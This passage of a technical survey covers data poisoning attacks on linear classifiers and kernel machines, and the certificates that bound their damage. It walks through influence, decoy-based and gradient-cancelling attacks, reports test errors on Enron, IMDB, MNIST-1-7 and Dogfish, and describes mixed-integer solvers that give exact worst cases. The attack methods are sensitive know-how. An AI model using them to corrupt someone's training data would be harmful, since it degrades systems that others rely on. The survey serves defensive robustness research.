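The rounded document also gives the attacker a nearly optimal point in every round, without an integer solver. Each δ_t in the earlier inequality is then at most the largest weight of any one word, so the upper and lower bounds on M should be nearly equal again once regret is small. On Enron this might take more than the 124 rounds that 3% poison allows, because the bound on average regret is ρG/√T, which 124 rounds reduce only by a factor of about 11.

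The slab adds another linear constraint, so a second count can be fractional. Rounding both counts to stay inside the sphere can push the document slightly past the slab's limit. The upper bound is still valid, but the rounded document's loss is then a less direct measure of how tight the bound is.

The modified constraint would remove most of the slack from fractional documents, but not the slack from the other approximations in the derivation. IMDB would still not look safe at 3% poison, because any valid bound on the test hinge loss has to be at least 0.23, the error rate that the 2017 attack reached.

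## What stronger attacks show about the true worst case

Raising the lower bound or lowering the upper bound can close a wide gap between them. A better attack raises the lower bound, but no attack can lower the upper bound, and a failed attack changes neither.

A failed attack can greatly understate the damage that poisoning can do. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison and a data-dependent filter, Koh and colleagues used gradient ascent and raised the test error by only 1.1 percentage points, or by 7.5 points when the attack updated its estimate of the filter between rounds. The semidefinite program of Steinhardt and colleagues had already raised it by 39 points. Koh and colleagues suspect that their attack was poorly tuned or that gradient methods work badly with this much poison. A designer who ran only the first attack would have underestimated the damage by a factor of about 35.

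### Two distinct points are enough

A theorem by Koh and colleagues reduces the search for the worst poisoned set to choosing two locations and the number of copies at each. Without it, the attacker would have to place every point separately. On Enron with 3% poison, this would mean choosing 5,116 word counts for each of 124 emails, or about 634,000 numbers.

The theorem applies to a regularised binary support vector machine behind a fixed filter that accepts a convex set of points for each label. If some set of N poisoned points makes the defender learn θ̂, so does a set of at most N points, counting repeats, that has only one distinct point per label.

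The proof starts from the condition for a minimum. Regularisation makes the training loss strictly convex, so θ̂ is the only model at which all the gradients cancel:

λθ̂ + Σ over D_c of ∇ℓ(θ̂; x, y) + Σ over D_p of ∇ℓ(θ̂; x, y) = 0

The poison affects this equation only through the last sum, so any poisoned set with the same sum gives the same model. Points with a margin above 1 contribute nothing, so the attacker can drop them. Points with a margin below 1 each contribute −y·x, so the attacker can average them within each label.

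For example, let θ̂ = (0.5, 0), and suppose the attack contains the positive points (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Their margins are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and their gradients add up to (0, −3). Three copies of their average, (0, 1), each have a margin of 0 and together give the same total gradient.

The hinge loss has a corner at a margin of exactly 1, so a point there can contribute any fraction of −y·x. The two-point version of an attack may then need a fractional number of copies of a point, such as 61.4. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, point out that the theorem therefore does not justify limiting an attack with a fixed whole number of points to two locations. For an attacker with 124 emails, rounding to 61 copies should matter little, but the difference matters if a solver is supposed to return an exact optimum.

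The theorem also covers logistic regression. For a support vector machine with k classes, Koh and colleagues prove that k(k − 1) distinct points are enough, which is 90 for the ten digits of MNIST.

Two of the conditions fail in practice. Whole-number word counts do not form a convex set, because averaging two emails usually gives fractional counts, so on text the attacker solves a relaxed problem and rounds the result. If the filter depends on the data, dropping the points with a margin above 1 can move a centroid, which is why the attacks on data-dependent filters needed up to four points. Koh and colleagues argue that gathering the poison in one place usually makes it look more normal to a filter. For example, a filter that removes points far from their nearest neighbours will keep a poisoned point surrounded by its own copies.

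### Three ways to search for the worst poison

Even with two locations, the attacker must solve a bilevel problem. Koh and colleagues simplify it by estimating the filter from clean data alone and assuming the filter discards no clean points. They then approximate the remaining problem in three ways.

The influence attack refines the gradient baseline from the image experiments and increases the test loss directly. It moves only one positive and one negative location, using a smoothed hinge loss to calculate the direction. If a location leaves the feasible set F, the attack returns it to the nearest feasible position. The attack can still stop at a local optimum, and it is slow because it has to estimate how the trained model would respond to each move.

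The optimality-condition attack, which Koh and colleagues call the KKT attack after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, chooses the harmful model first. This model, the decoy, should have a high test error but a fairly low loss on clean training data, since otherwise the defender would prefer another model. To find candidates, the attacker adds mislabelled test examples to the clean data and trains on the result. The attacker then looks for feasible points x₊ and x₋ that make the gradients cancel at the decoy:

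minimise ‖g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ_decoy‖²

Here g is the average clean gradient at the decoy, ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of positive and negative poison, and both points must have a margin of at most 1. If the minimum is zero, the defender learns exactly the decoy. The problem is convex once ε₊ and ε₋ are fixed, so the attacker can solve it for several splits at each decoy. On Enron, Koh and colleagues tried seven splits for each of 48 decoys.

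The min-max attack keeps the 2017 algorithm but also requires every poisoned point to have a low loss under a decoy. This addresses a weakness of the original attack at small ε, where the model can leave the poison unfitted. Fitting the poison now pulls the model towards the decoy. The requirement can reduce the total training loss while raising the test error, so the new attack may give a weaker lower bound on the minimax loss M but a stronger one on the worst-case test loss, which is what the defender cares about. The requirement cannot be applied directly to the upper bound, because real attackers do not have to obey it. Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoys could tighten the certificate in another way.

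### Results against five filters

In the main experiments, the attacker added 3% poison. The defender fitted a filter to the clean and poisoned data together and removed 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues tested each poisoned set against five filters separately: the sphere, the slab, one that removes points with high training loss, one that removes points far from their nearest neighbours, and one that removes points outside the main directions of variation in the data. An attack's score is the lowest test error it caused across the five. An attacker who knew which filter to expect would have fewer constraints to satisfy, so the scores may understate the worst case for a given filter.

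The best attack raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB. The Enron results for all three attacks follow.

| Attack | Test error, attacker knows the test set | Test error, attacker sees only training data | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 4.7 hours |
| Optimality-condition | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
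| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

At an error of 23.7%, the poisoned model misclassifies about 245 of the 1,035 test emails, compared with about 30 for a model trained on clean data. The ranking of the attacks is less certain than it appears in the table, because an appendix to the same paper gives 23% for the influence attack.

The column without the test set is closer to the original game, which defines damage as the loss on fresh examples. An attacker who knows the 1,035 test emails can exploit their peculiarities, and some of that damage would not carry over to other emails. Therefore, 19.0% is the safer lower bound for the error rate on new email. It has a sampling error of about 1.2 points and is still more than six times the clean error.

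On IMDB, the 2017 attack reached 23% with 3% poison, but the difference between 23% and 29% is not purely the result of a better attack. In 2017, the poison had to pass both the sphere and the slab, centred on the true centroids. Koh and colleagues used one filter at a time and estimated its centroids from poisoned data. The thresholds may have differed too. If Steinhardt and colleagues used the 30% thresholds from their illustration of the filters, their attacker had a much smaller region in which to place poison than one facing a filter that removes 5%. Steinhardt and colleagues also weakened their attack by using a stricter radius to allow for rounding.

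The 29% is thus a lower bound for a different defence from the one Steinhardt and colleagues certified. The 23% is still the right figure to compare with the 2017 upper bound to see how loose that bound is.

An Enron experiment that changed only the attack gives a fairer measure of progress. With the improved rounding but without the decoy requirement, the min-max attack caused 10.0% error against the filter that removes high-loss points. Adding the requirement let the attack evade that filter and reach its full error rate. The gain is large, but the 2017 certificate does not cover this filter.

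On the image datasets, Koh and colleagues report results only for the influence attack. With 3% poison, it raised the Dogfish error from 1% to 8% and left the MNIST-1-7 error almost unchanged. The Dogfish result is twice the highest error that Steinhardt and colleagues measured behind the oracle filter, even though they used up to ten times as much poison. This gap may arise because their attack maximised training loss rather than test error, but the filters again differed, and the influence attack had access to the test set. The 8% error does not contradict any of the earlier upper bounds, since it is below both the 10% limit for the oracle filter and the training loss of roughly 0.12 that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for data-dependent filters and at most 5% poison.

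For MNIST-1-7, the evidence that small amounts of poison do limited harm still comes from the upper bounds, not from this unsuccessful attack.

### Attacks that aim for a chosen model

If the optimality-condition attack misses its decoy, we cannot tell whether the search was poor or the decoy was out of reach. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) addresses both possibilities with an attack that trains a model on the data so far, adds the point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target θ_p, and repeats. The paper proves that the trained model approaches any target that some training set could produce. For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, the difference between the two models' losses on any permitted point shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/T, where T is the number of poisoned points.

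They also prove a lower limit on the number of points needed. Leaving out regularisation, which adds a term to the top and bottom of the fraction, every rival model θ that does better on clean data gives the limit

|D_p| ≥ [L(θ_p; D_c) − L(θ; D_c)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y)]

The numerator is the target's disadvantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned point can reduce it. With fewer points than this ratio, the rival still has the lower total loss, so the defender will not learn the target. If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of points is enough.

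In the earlier example, half of the n clean examples are at (2, 0) and half are at (−2, 0). Suppose the attacker wants training to produce the model (−0.5, 0), which gets every prediction wrong and has a loss of 2 on each clean example. The all-zero model has a loss of 1 on every possible point, so the target model's total loss on the clean data is higher by n. Each poisoned point can reduce this gap by at most 1, because the hinge loss is never negative. The attacker therefore needs at least n poisoned points, however far away they are. With a sphere defence of radius 1.5, the target model has a loss of at least 1.25 on every feasible point, so the all-zero model always does better and no amount of poison can produce the target.

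Suya and colleagues tested the attack without any filter. For support vector machines on the two image datasets, they compared the number of points the attack used with the lower limit for the model it produced.

| Dataset | Test error reached | Points used | Lower limit for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5.4% | 1,737 (13% of clean data) | 874 (7%) |
| MNIST-1-7 | 9.8% | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 (30%) |
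| MNIST-1-7 | 14.1% | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 (38%) |
| Dogfish | 10.2% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 (0.8%) |
| Dogfish | 18.0% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 (2.5%) |
| Dogfish | 28.3% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 (4.6%) |

The attack used at most about twice the minimum poison needed to produce the same model, so a more efficient attack could reduce the amount by at most about half. A different model with the same test error might need less poison, though. The table also suggests how much the filters help on Dogfish. Without them, 9.4% poison caused 28% error, whereas the oracle filter kept the measured error at or below 4% with 30% poison.

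### Which models an attacker can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive a threshold for ε from the target and the clean data alone, without any training. They too start from the requirement that the gradients cancel at the target. For a linear model, taking the inner product of the gradient equation with the target's weights gives a condition on margins.

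With the hinge loss and no regularisation, the clean term c is the sum of the clean examples' margins under the target, counting only margins below 1, divided by n and with its sign reversed. If c is positive, the poison has to offset it. A poisoned point with margin t below 1 contributes −t, so each point offsets at most 1 and the attacker needs ε ≥ c. In the example, the reversed model gives every clean example a margin of −1, so c = 1 and the attacker again needs as much poison as clean data. With the logistic loss, each point offsets at most about 0.28, which raises the threshold for a given clean term.

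If c is negative and the attacker can place points anywhere, any positive amount of poison is enough. Shrinking a target's weights does not change its predictions, and once the weights are so small that every clean margin is below 1, c is the negative of the average clean margin. So without a filter, a very small amount of distant poison can produce the predictions of any linear classifier whose average clean margin is positive. With two equal classes, that includes every boundary direction less than a right angle from the one that best separates the centroids, and a classifier close to that limit may do little better than guessing. A filter blocks this attack by excluding the distant points. Crossing the threshold is then still necessary, but it no longer guarantees success.

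Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on a small two-dimensional dataset, using targets that misclassified every test example. Their attack, gradient cancelling, cut logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to 0% only when ε was at or above the predicted value. It refines the optimality-condition attack and works with any differentiable loss.

Lu and colleagues also attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with no filter. With 3% poison, gradient cancelling reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points, from 92%, while two earlier attacks reduced it by about 3 points each. The stronger attack raised the known lower bound on the damage sevenfold, with no change in the defence. About half of the increase depended on impossible images, since the loss fell to 11 points when the poison was clipped to the range of the clean data. *Sever*, a defence that filters by gradients, reduced the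 loss further, to just under 10 points.

An attack can do harm even when it aims for a target it cannot reach. In the same experiment, the target had a threshold of 1.15, so reaching it exactly required more poison than clean data. Reaching it would have lowered accuracy by 71 points. With only 10% poison, gradient cancelling fell short of the target but still lowered accuracy by 64 points.

Thresholds for individual targets therefore do not easily yield a certificate. To prove that the error stays below 10%, a designer would have to rule out every model with a higher error, and Lu and colleagues concede that this may be computationally infeasible for a large set of targets. The 2017 upper bound covers all models at once, but it counts only the poison's loss under the rival model and ignores its loss under the model the defender learns. Suya and colleagues' limit subtracts the loss under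 the learned model, so it can be tighter for a given target.

### Attacks on linear models since 2025

Recent work has mostly turned to other linear models. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) treats categories as yes-or-no choices, which makes the attacker's problem partly discrete, as it is with word counts. The method alternates between local optimisation of the numerical features and a heuristic for the categories. It beat the earlier benchmark on every dataset tested, but does not guarantee an optimal attack.

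*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) applies a new solver to a regression attack that changes existing training data instead of adding points. Changes of at most 3% of the size of the response vector more than doubled the validation error from its clean value of 8.48. Because this attacker can alter existing data, the result does not give a lower bound on the worst case for attacks that only add points.

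Costa and colleagues stay closer to the original game. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and features between 0 and 1, and maximises the logistic loss on the clean training data. Unlike the minimax loss, this objective excludes the loss on the poisoned points. Attacks found by local optimisation worsened predictions on most of the eight datasets.

None of these three studies tests the sphere and slab filters, so they do not raise the lower bounds for Enron or IMDB. Most of the attacks also rely on local search or heuristics, which do not show how far the result falls short of the worst case.

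## Exact solutions of small poisoning problems

A global solver searches for the worst attack and, unlike local search, also proves an upper bound on the damage any attack can do. The solution is exact when the damage from the worst attack found equals that bound. In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues applied such a solver to the complete training run of small linear models.

### Training as a set of constraints

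The attacker's bilevel problem becomes a single-level one if training itself enters it as a list of equations. Sosnin and colleagues write out every step of gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the loss. For a linear classifier and an attacker who may change up to k training examples, the program contains:

1. a variable s_i for each training example, equal to 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise, with a total of at most k;
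2. the features and label of each example after the attack, which must match the originals if s_i = 0;
3. the margin, hinge loss and gradient of every example at every training step that uses it;
4. the new weights after each step, which equal the old weights minus the learning rate times the average gradient;
5. a variable for each test example, equal to 1 if the final model gets it wrong.

The solver maximises the number of test errors. This is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, because some variables must be whole numbers and some constraints multiply two unknowns, such as a weight and a changed feature. Commercial solvers accept such programs and will find the global optimum given enough time. The program grows with the length of training, because each step needs its own copy of the weights and a yes-or-no variable for each hinge loss. Four passes over 80 examples require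 320 of these yes-or-no variables.

### Closing the gap by branch and bound

The solver uses branch and bound, as in the search for a single harmful email, but each candidate solution is a complete attack on the training set. The proved limit comes from a relaxation that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. With a budget of three label flips, for example, an attacker in the relaxed problem can flip 30 labels by a tenth each.

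Suppose there are 40 test examples, the best attack so far causes 9 errors, and the relaxation gives a limit of 14.6. The solver picks a label that the relaxed attacker has partly flipped, and creates one branch in which the attacker must flip it and another in which it stays unchanged. If the limits for these branches are 9.7 and 13.2, the solver can drop the branch with 9.7, because errors come in whole numbers and no attack there can cause more than 9. The overall limit is now 13.2, and the solver splits the remaining branch. Once every branch has a limit below 10, the solver has proved that 9 errors is the worst case.

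If the solver runs out of time with an upper bound of 13.2, the worst case must lie between 9 and 13 errors. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the solver can also start from an attack found by any other method. A strong starting attack lets it discard branches sooner.

### Big-M constants

The hinge loss is max(0, r), where r is 1 minus the margin. To express this maximum with linear constraints, the program uses a yes-or-no variable h and two constants L and U, chosen so that r lies between them under every permitted attack:

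loss ≥ r, loss ≥ 0, loss ≤ r − L(1 − h), loss ≤ U·h

The constraints force the loss to equal r when h = 1 and 0 when h = 0. Optimisation researchers call L and U big-M constants, but this M is unrelated to the minimax loss M.

Constants that are too small in magnitude can exclude real attacks and make the certificate false. People often choose them by trial and error, but Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, give a simple counterexample in which this method misses the true optimum. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) discusses a proof that checking whether given constants are valid is co-NP-complete for linear two-level problems, so an efficient general test is unlikely. The paper adds that valid constants might still be easy to compute if they are allowed to be much larger than necessary.

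Constants that are too large are safe, but they weaken the relaxation. Suppose an example has r = 0 and a true loss of 0, and h is a fraction.

| L and U | Highest loss the relaxation allows |
|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| −10 and 10 | 5 |
| −100 and 100 | 50 |

The value in each row is highest at h = 0.5. Branching on h removes the error, but a program with hundreds of such variables may need very many branches.

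For a training run, valid constants are easy to obtain with interval arithmetic. The starting weights are known exactly, and from there one can track the smallest and largest possible value of every quantity. The intervals tend to widen at each step, though, because this method forgets how quantities depend on each other. Consider a model with a single weight θ, the loss (θ − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1. One step of gradient descent gives

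θ − 0.2(θ − 1) = 0.8θ + 0.2

Suppose a training step subtracts 0.2(θ − 1) from θ. If θ starts between 0 and 1, it ends between 0.2 and 1, so the range shrinks by a fifth. Interval arithmetic computes the range of 0.2(θ − 1), which is −0.2 to 0, and subtracts it from the range of θ as if the two could vary separately. The result is 0 to 1.2, a fifth wider than the original range. After 14 steps, the true range has a width of 0.04 and the computed one a width of 12.8. The constants for the test predictions are the loosest because they accumulate the slack from every training step.

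### Results on Iris, Diabetes and Halfmoons

Sosnin and colleagues tested three small problems, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads for each run.

| | Iris | Diabetes | Halfmoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | tell two flower species apart | predict disease progression | separate two interleaved half-circles |
| Training examples | 80 | 320 | 100 |
| Test examples | 20 | 89 | 40 |
| Features | 4 | 10 | 9, computed from 2 coordinates |
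| Attack | replace 8 examples | shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 | flip labels |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved optimality only for fewer than six flipped labels. For six or more, it still gave a valid upper bound on the damage, but not the exact worst case. Brute force can also solve much of the range that the solver did. For budgets of up to about four flips out of 100 labels, there are about 4 million possible sets of flips, and one can retrain the model for each. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

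The Diabetes attack was designed to keep the training loss high throughout the run, and the optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. Fifty changed labels are many more than the solver could handle on Halfmoons, but the squared loss used for regression needs no binary variables, so the program is easier to solve.

Earlier relaxation-based methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these settings, which is no guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in the earlier work. A fixed number of changed examples has more influence in a smaller dataset. The comparison therefore shows only that the older methods fail on small datasets.

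The Iris experiment measured the effect of several improvements to the program. The most important constants bound the final model's score on each test example. Tightening all of them directly would require solving 40 extra optimisation problems, each about as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead add one artificial test point that can lie anywhere in a region enclosing all the real ones, and compute its lowest and highest possible scores. This requires solving two problems, and these bounds hold for all 20 test examples.

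They also separate the original examples from the replacements. In the simplest version of the program, any training example could become an arbitrary point, so every example needs loose constants. The improved version keeps the 80 originals unchanged, adds eight free points and lets the attacker swap the gradients of these points into the weight updates, so only the eight free points need loose constants.

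Both changes made the proved limit fall faster but had little effect on the best attack found. A search routine improved the attacks by swapping a few poisoned and clean examples at a time and retraining many candidate models in parallel. The routine is efficient because the attacker's choices determine every other variable, while branch and bound treats all the variables as unknown. With this routine, the solver proved optimality much faster.

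### Bounding one training step at a time

Larger models need a method that takes less computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a region guaranteed to contain the trained weights after any permitted attack. At each training step, it enlarges the region to cover every possible update. A test prediction is safe if every model in the final region agrees on it.

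The fastest version keeps one interval per weight and typically less than doubles the training time. Besides discarding dependencies, it overestimates the attacker in two ways. It picks the worst k examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them, and it allows k changes in every batch, the group of examples used in one training step. These errors matter less when batches are large. In one experiment, researchers retrained the last layer of a neural network on retinal scans in batches of 6,000 images. Certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before retraining until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong.

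*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) solves each training step exactly and then keeps only the lowest and highest value of each weight. This requires two optimization programs per weight at each step. In the one-weight example, it would give the correct range of 0.2 to 1, so intervals can shrink as training converges. On a half-moons dataset where the attacker could shift every feature of every training example by up to 0.01, it certified 81.4% accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 69.0% for two earlier methods. With shifts of up to 0.0001, all three certified 83% to 84%.

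The amount of computation depends heavily on the attack and the batch size. Over the first two steps, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 examples and shifts of up to 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and shifts of up to 0.1.

Solving each training step exactly still loses information between steps, because keeping a separate interval for each weight allows combinations of weights that no attack can produce. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues measured this loss on a support vector machine with 10 weights, 128 training examples and 14 training steps, where the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the 10 final intervals.

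| Method | Total width | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact program, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| All steps together, fractional choices and approximate products | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| All steps together, fractional choices and exact products | 201.9 | 9 hours |
| All steps together, yes-or-no choices and approximate products | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
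| All steps together, exact | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Nearly all the slack in the full program comes from letting yes-or-no choices take fractional values. This adds about 187 to the width, while approximating the products of unknowns by linear constraints adds only 1.3. The exact program for the whole run is faster than the one that handles five steps at a time, probably because the full run has only 128 possible label flips and a known starting point, whereas each later block starts from a continuous range of weights.

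For a single flip, the answer could be checked by retraining on all 128 altered datasets. Each end of every interval was reached by at least one retrained model, so the intervals could not be narrower. They still certified slightly fewer predictions than were actually safe, because they ignore dependencies between the final weights.

### Kernel machines and optimality conditions

For a convex loss, there is a way to avoid writing out the training steps. The program can require the weights to satisfy the conditions for a minimum, the same conditions that the optimality-condition attack uses. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, do this for kernel support vector machines, which compare examples using a similarity function Q called a kernel. The model assigns a weight α_i between 0 and C to each training example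 and predicts the label of a new example x from the sign of

Σ y_i·α_i·Q(x_i, x)

The constant C sets how strongly training penalises errors. If Q is the ordinary inner product, this is a linear support vector machine with θ = Σ y_i·α_i·x_i. At the minimum, α_i is 0 for examples with a margin above 1, C for those with a margin below 1, and anywhere from 0 to C for those with a margin of exactly 1.

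Yes-or-no variables select the case that applies to each example. This again requires big-M constants, but valid ones are easy to derive here because C limits the weights and the kernel values are known. Flipping labels doesn't change the kernel values, so the only products of unknowns involve labels. Because each label is +1 or −1, linear constraints can represent those products exactly. The result is a mixed-integer linear program whose solution is the true worst case.

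*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who change features instead. Those changes alter the kernel values, so the program contains products of unknown kernel values and unknown weights. The researchers bound each kernel value above and below and replace the products with linear constraints. When compared with actual attacks, the resulting certificates were tight for small changes but loose for larger ones.

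These certificates also apply to very wide neural networks, because a support vector machine with a suitable kernel makes the same predictions as an infinitely wide network. For networks of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability and if they are wide enough.

Sabanayagam and colleagues certify robustness in two ways. A separate certificate for each test example lets the attacker choose the most harmful label flips for that example alone. A collective certificate requires one set of flips for the whole test set, which is closer to the average damage that Steinhardt and colleagues bound. They tested both on a two-class version of Cora-ML, a network of linked scientific papers, using 20 labelled papers for training. With four flips, the separate certificates guaranteed no predictions for any of the graph-based models, while the collective certificate guaranteed more than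 40% of predictions for each model shown.

The problem has three yes-or-no variables per training label, plus one per test example for a collective certificate. Later work by some of the same researchers puts the practical limit at a few hundred labelled examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by making C very small. No margin can then exceed 1, so every α_i equals C whatever the labels are, and the prediction is the sign of Σ y_i·Q(x_i, x).

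The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. Suppose the sum is 3.0 and the largest contributions are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Each flip subtracts twice the contribution, so the sum falls to 1.4, then 0.4, then −0.4, and changing this prediction takes at least three flips. The calculation is fast enough for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images, where some predictions remained certified after 1,000 flips.

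Such a small C restricts the model. With an ordinary inner product and two classes of equal size, the model's weights point along the line between the class centroids, so training cannot adjust the boundary to the examples near it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy on clean data remained competitive, but they acknowledge that this choice of C may not give the best accuracy.

### How these problems differ from the sphere and slab game

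None of these certificates gives the exact worst case for Steinhardt and colleagues' game, because the attacker here replaces, shifts or relabels existing examples instead of adding new ones, and the defender uses no outlier filter. An attacker who can only flip labels also cannot control the features.

The programs that write out the steps of gradient descent also fix the initial weights and the order of the training data. Each certificate therefore applies to only one random seed, and a defender who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate. The attacker knows the seed and can exploit it.

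These programs also certify the model after a set number of steps, whether or not training has converged. The Diabetes attack exploits this by keeping the loss from settling. The attack has no counterpart in the original game, where the defender always minimizes the training loss. The exact certificates for kernel machines are closer to that game because they assume a global minimum and do not depend on a seed or data order.

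Costa and colleagues' model of the attacker is the closest to the original, because their program adds points to the training set. Their reformulation, which uses the optimality conditions of logistic regression, greatly improved the bounds the solver could prove. But proving that an attack was globally optimal was still difficult, and they note that earlier work on regression had managed it only for toy examples.

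A fixed sphere and slab would fit into these programs fairly easily. Sosnin and colleagues allow replacement points from any region defined by linear and quadratic constraints, and the slab constraint is linear and the sphere constraint quadratic. The solution would give the worst test error directly, rather than through the minimax loss, and so would show how loose the 2017 upper bound is.

Size is the main obstacle. Encoding the optimality conditions with two binary variables per clean example would take about 26,000 variables for MNIST-1-7 and 3,600 for Dogfish, before counting the poisoned points. The poisoned points' features would also add products of unknowns, which do not arise when the attacker only flips labels.

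## Which approximations make the bounds loose

A certificate can exceed the real damage for several reasons, and it helps to write them as a sum. Take the attack that achieves the minimax loss M and the model that the defender learns from it. Let min U be the lowest value of U(θ) when the search for the worst point is exact. Then, on the clean training data,

U* − error = (U* − min U) + (min U − M) + ε·(average loss on the poison) + (hinge loss − error)

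None of the four terms can be negative. Another attack might cause more errors than this one, so U* overstates the worst case by at most the sum of the four terms.

Steinhardt and colleagues judge their bounds by comparing U* with A, the training loss that the candidate attack causes. Both include the loss on the poison and both measure hinge loss, so a gap between them can come only from the first two terms or from a weak attack. The last two terms remain even when U* equals A.

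### The poison's own loss

In the two-centroid example with the sphere defence alone, M is exactly 0.5ε, and all of it is loss on the poisoned points. With ε = 0.3, the certificate is 0.15 but the harm is zero. A tighter bound on M would not reduce this gap, because the certificate already equals M.

This term cannot exceed the rise in clean loss needed to fit the poison completely, because otherwise fitting the poison would give a lower total loss. On the image datasets, where the model fitted 30% poison almost perfectly, the term was close to zero. U also rises with ε, so at any smaller ε the term is at most 0.07 minus the clean loss on MNIST-1-7 and 0.10 minus the clean loss on Dogfish.

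The evidence on text is indirect. In an Enron experiment, the basic min-max attack, without a decoy, reached only 10.0% test error because the filter for high-loss points caught much of its poison. The full attack, which kept each point's loss under the decoy model at or below 0.25, got past that filter.

Much of the basic attack's poison therefore had a high loss under the trained model. Koh and colleagues report only test error, so how much of the training loss this poison accounts for is unknown. A designer could find out by splitting A into its clean and poisoned parts. At ε = 0.03, each unit of average loss on the poison adds 0.03 to M, so poison with an average loss of 0.25 adds less than 0.01.

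### Hinge loss and errors

Even a perfect bound on clean hinge loss can be far above the error rate. Here are three ways for 1,000 examples to have an average hinge loss of 0.1:

| Losses | Misclassified examples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples just over 1, the rest 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 examples at 10, the rest 0 | 10 | 1% |
| all 1,000 examples at 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

A certificate of 0.1 is consistent with all three. It equals the error rate only if every mistake is narrow and every correct prediction has a margin of at least 1.

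The measured losses fall between these extremes. Under the strongest attacks on data-dependent filters, hinge loss was 1.7 times the error rate on MNIST-1-7 (0.69 against 0.40) and 2.7 times on Dogfish (0.59 against 0.22). Without poison, the ratios were about 3 and 5. The clean MNIST-1-7 model already has a test hinge loss of 0.03 and an error rate of 0.01, so part of the 0.07 certificate reflects loss that is present without an attack.

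Suya and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for 3% poison and no outlier filter.

| | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 20.1% | 34.9% |
| Error under the best known attack | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| Error without poison | 1.2% | 0.8% |

They suspect that the difference between hinge loss and error explains much of the gap, and that the true worst case is well below the upper bound. This seems plausible, but the bound also includes the loss on the poisoned points, and their definition of the loss includes a penalty for large weights. The figures show only the combined size of these effects.

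The hinge loss also causes real damage that no better certificate could remove. Koh and colleagues note that if the defender could minimise the number of training errors directly, the poison could add at most one clean error per poisoned point. This is because the learned model would make no more errors on all the data than the best clean model, which gets at most εn poisoned points wrong. With 3% poison, a training error of 12% could rise to at most 15%. The 2017 attack on IMDB instead raised test error from 12% to 23%, because one point with a large hinge loss can outweigh many ordinary examples. But minimising errors directly is computationally hard in the worst case, and a bounded, non-convex substitute would let the attacker steer training into a bad local minimum.

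### Too few rounds, impossible points and missed attacks

The regret bound ρG/√T can be weak at 3% poison because there is only one round per poisoned point. The values in the table rest on the assumptions that no clean or feasible vector is longer than R and that ρR = 1.

| Dataset | Rounds | Guaranteed limit on U* − A |
|---|---|---|
| Dogfish | 54 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 124 | 0.09 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 390 | 0.05 |
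| IMDB | 750 | 0.04 |

For Enron and IMDB, the limit also requires an exact search for the worst document. The limits grow in proportion to ρR, so with ρR = 5 the guarantee for Dogfish would be 0.70, which is useless. The actual gap can be much smaller, as it was on the image data.

Stopping the minimisation early can leave the upper bound U* too high, but a designer can keep minimising U(θ) after the attack is complete. Suya and colleagues used 30,000 steps. Poor early points also have a large effect on a small attack. On Dogfish, the attack has only 54 points, so each one makes up nearly 2% of it. A burn-in period removes the poor early points.

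More rounds cannot remove the second term, min U − M, which is the price of letting the attacker choose last. For a fixed, convex filter this price is tiny. The averaging argument behind the two-location theorem shows that the ideal attack needs only one location per label, perhaps with fractional numbers of copies. Rounding these to whole numbers moves at most one point from one location to the other, so

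min U − M ≤ (1 + ρR)/n

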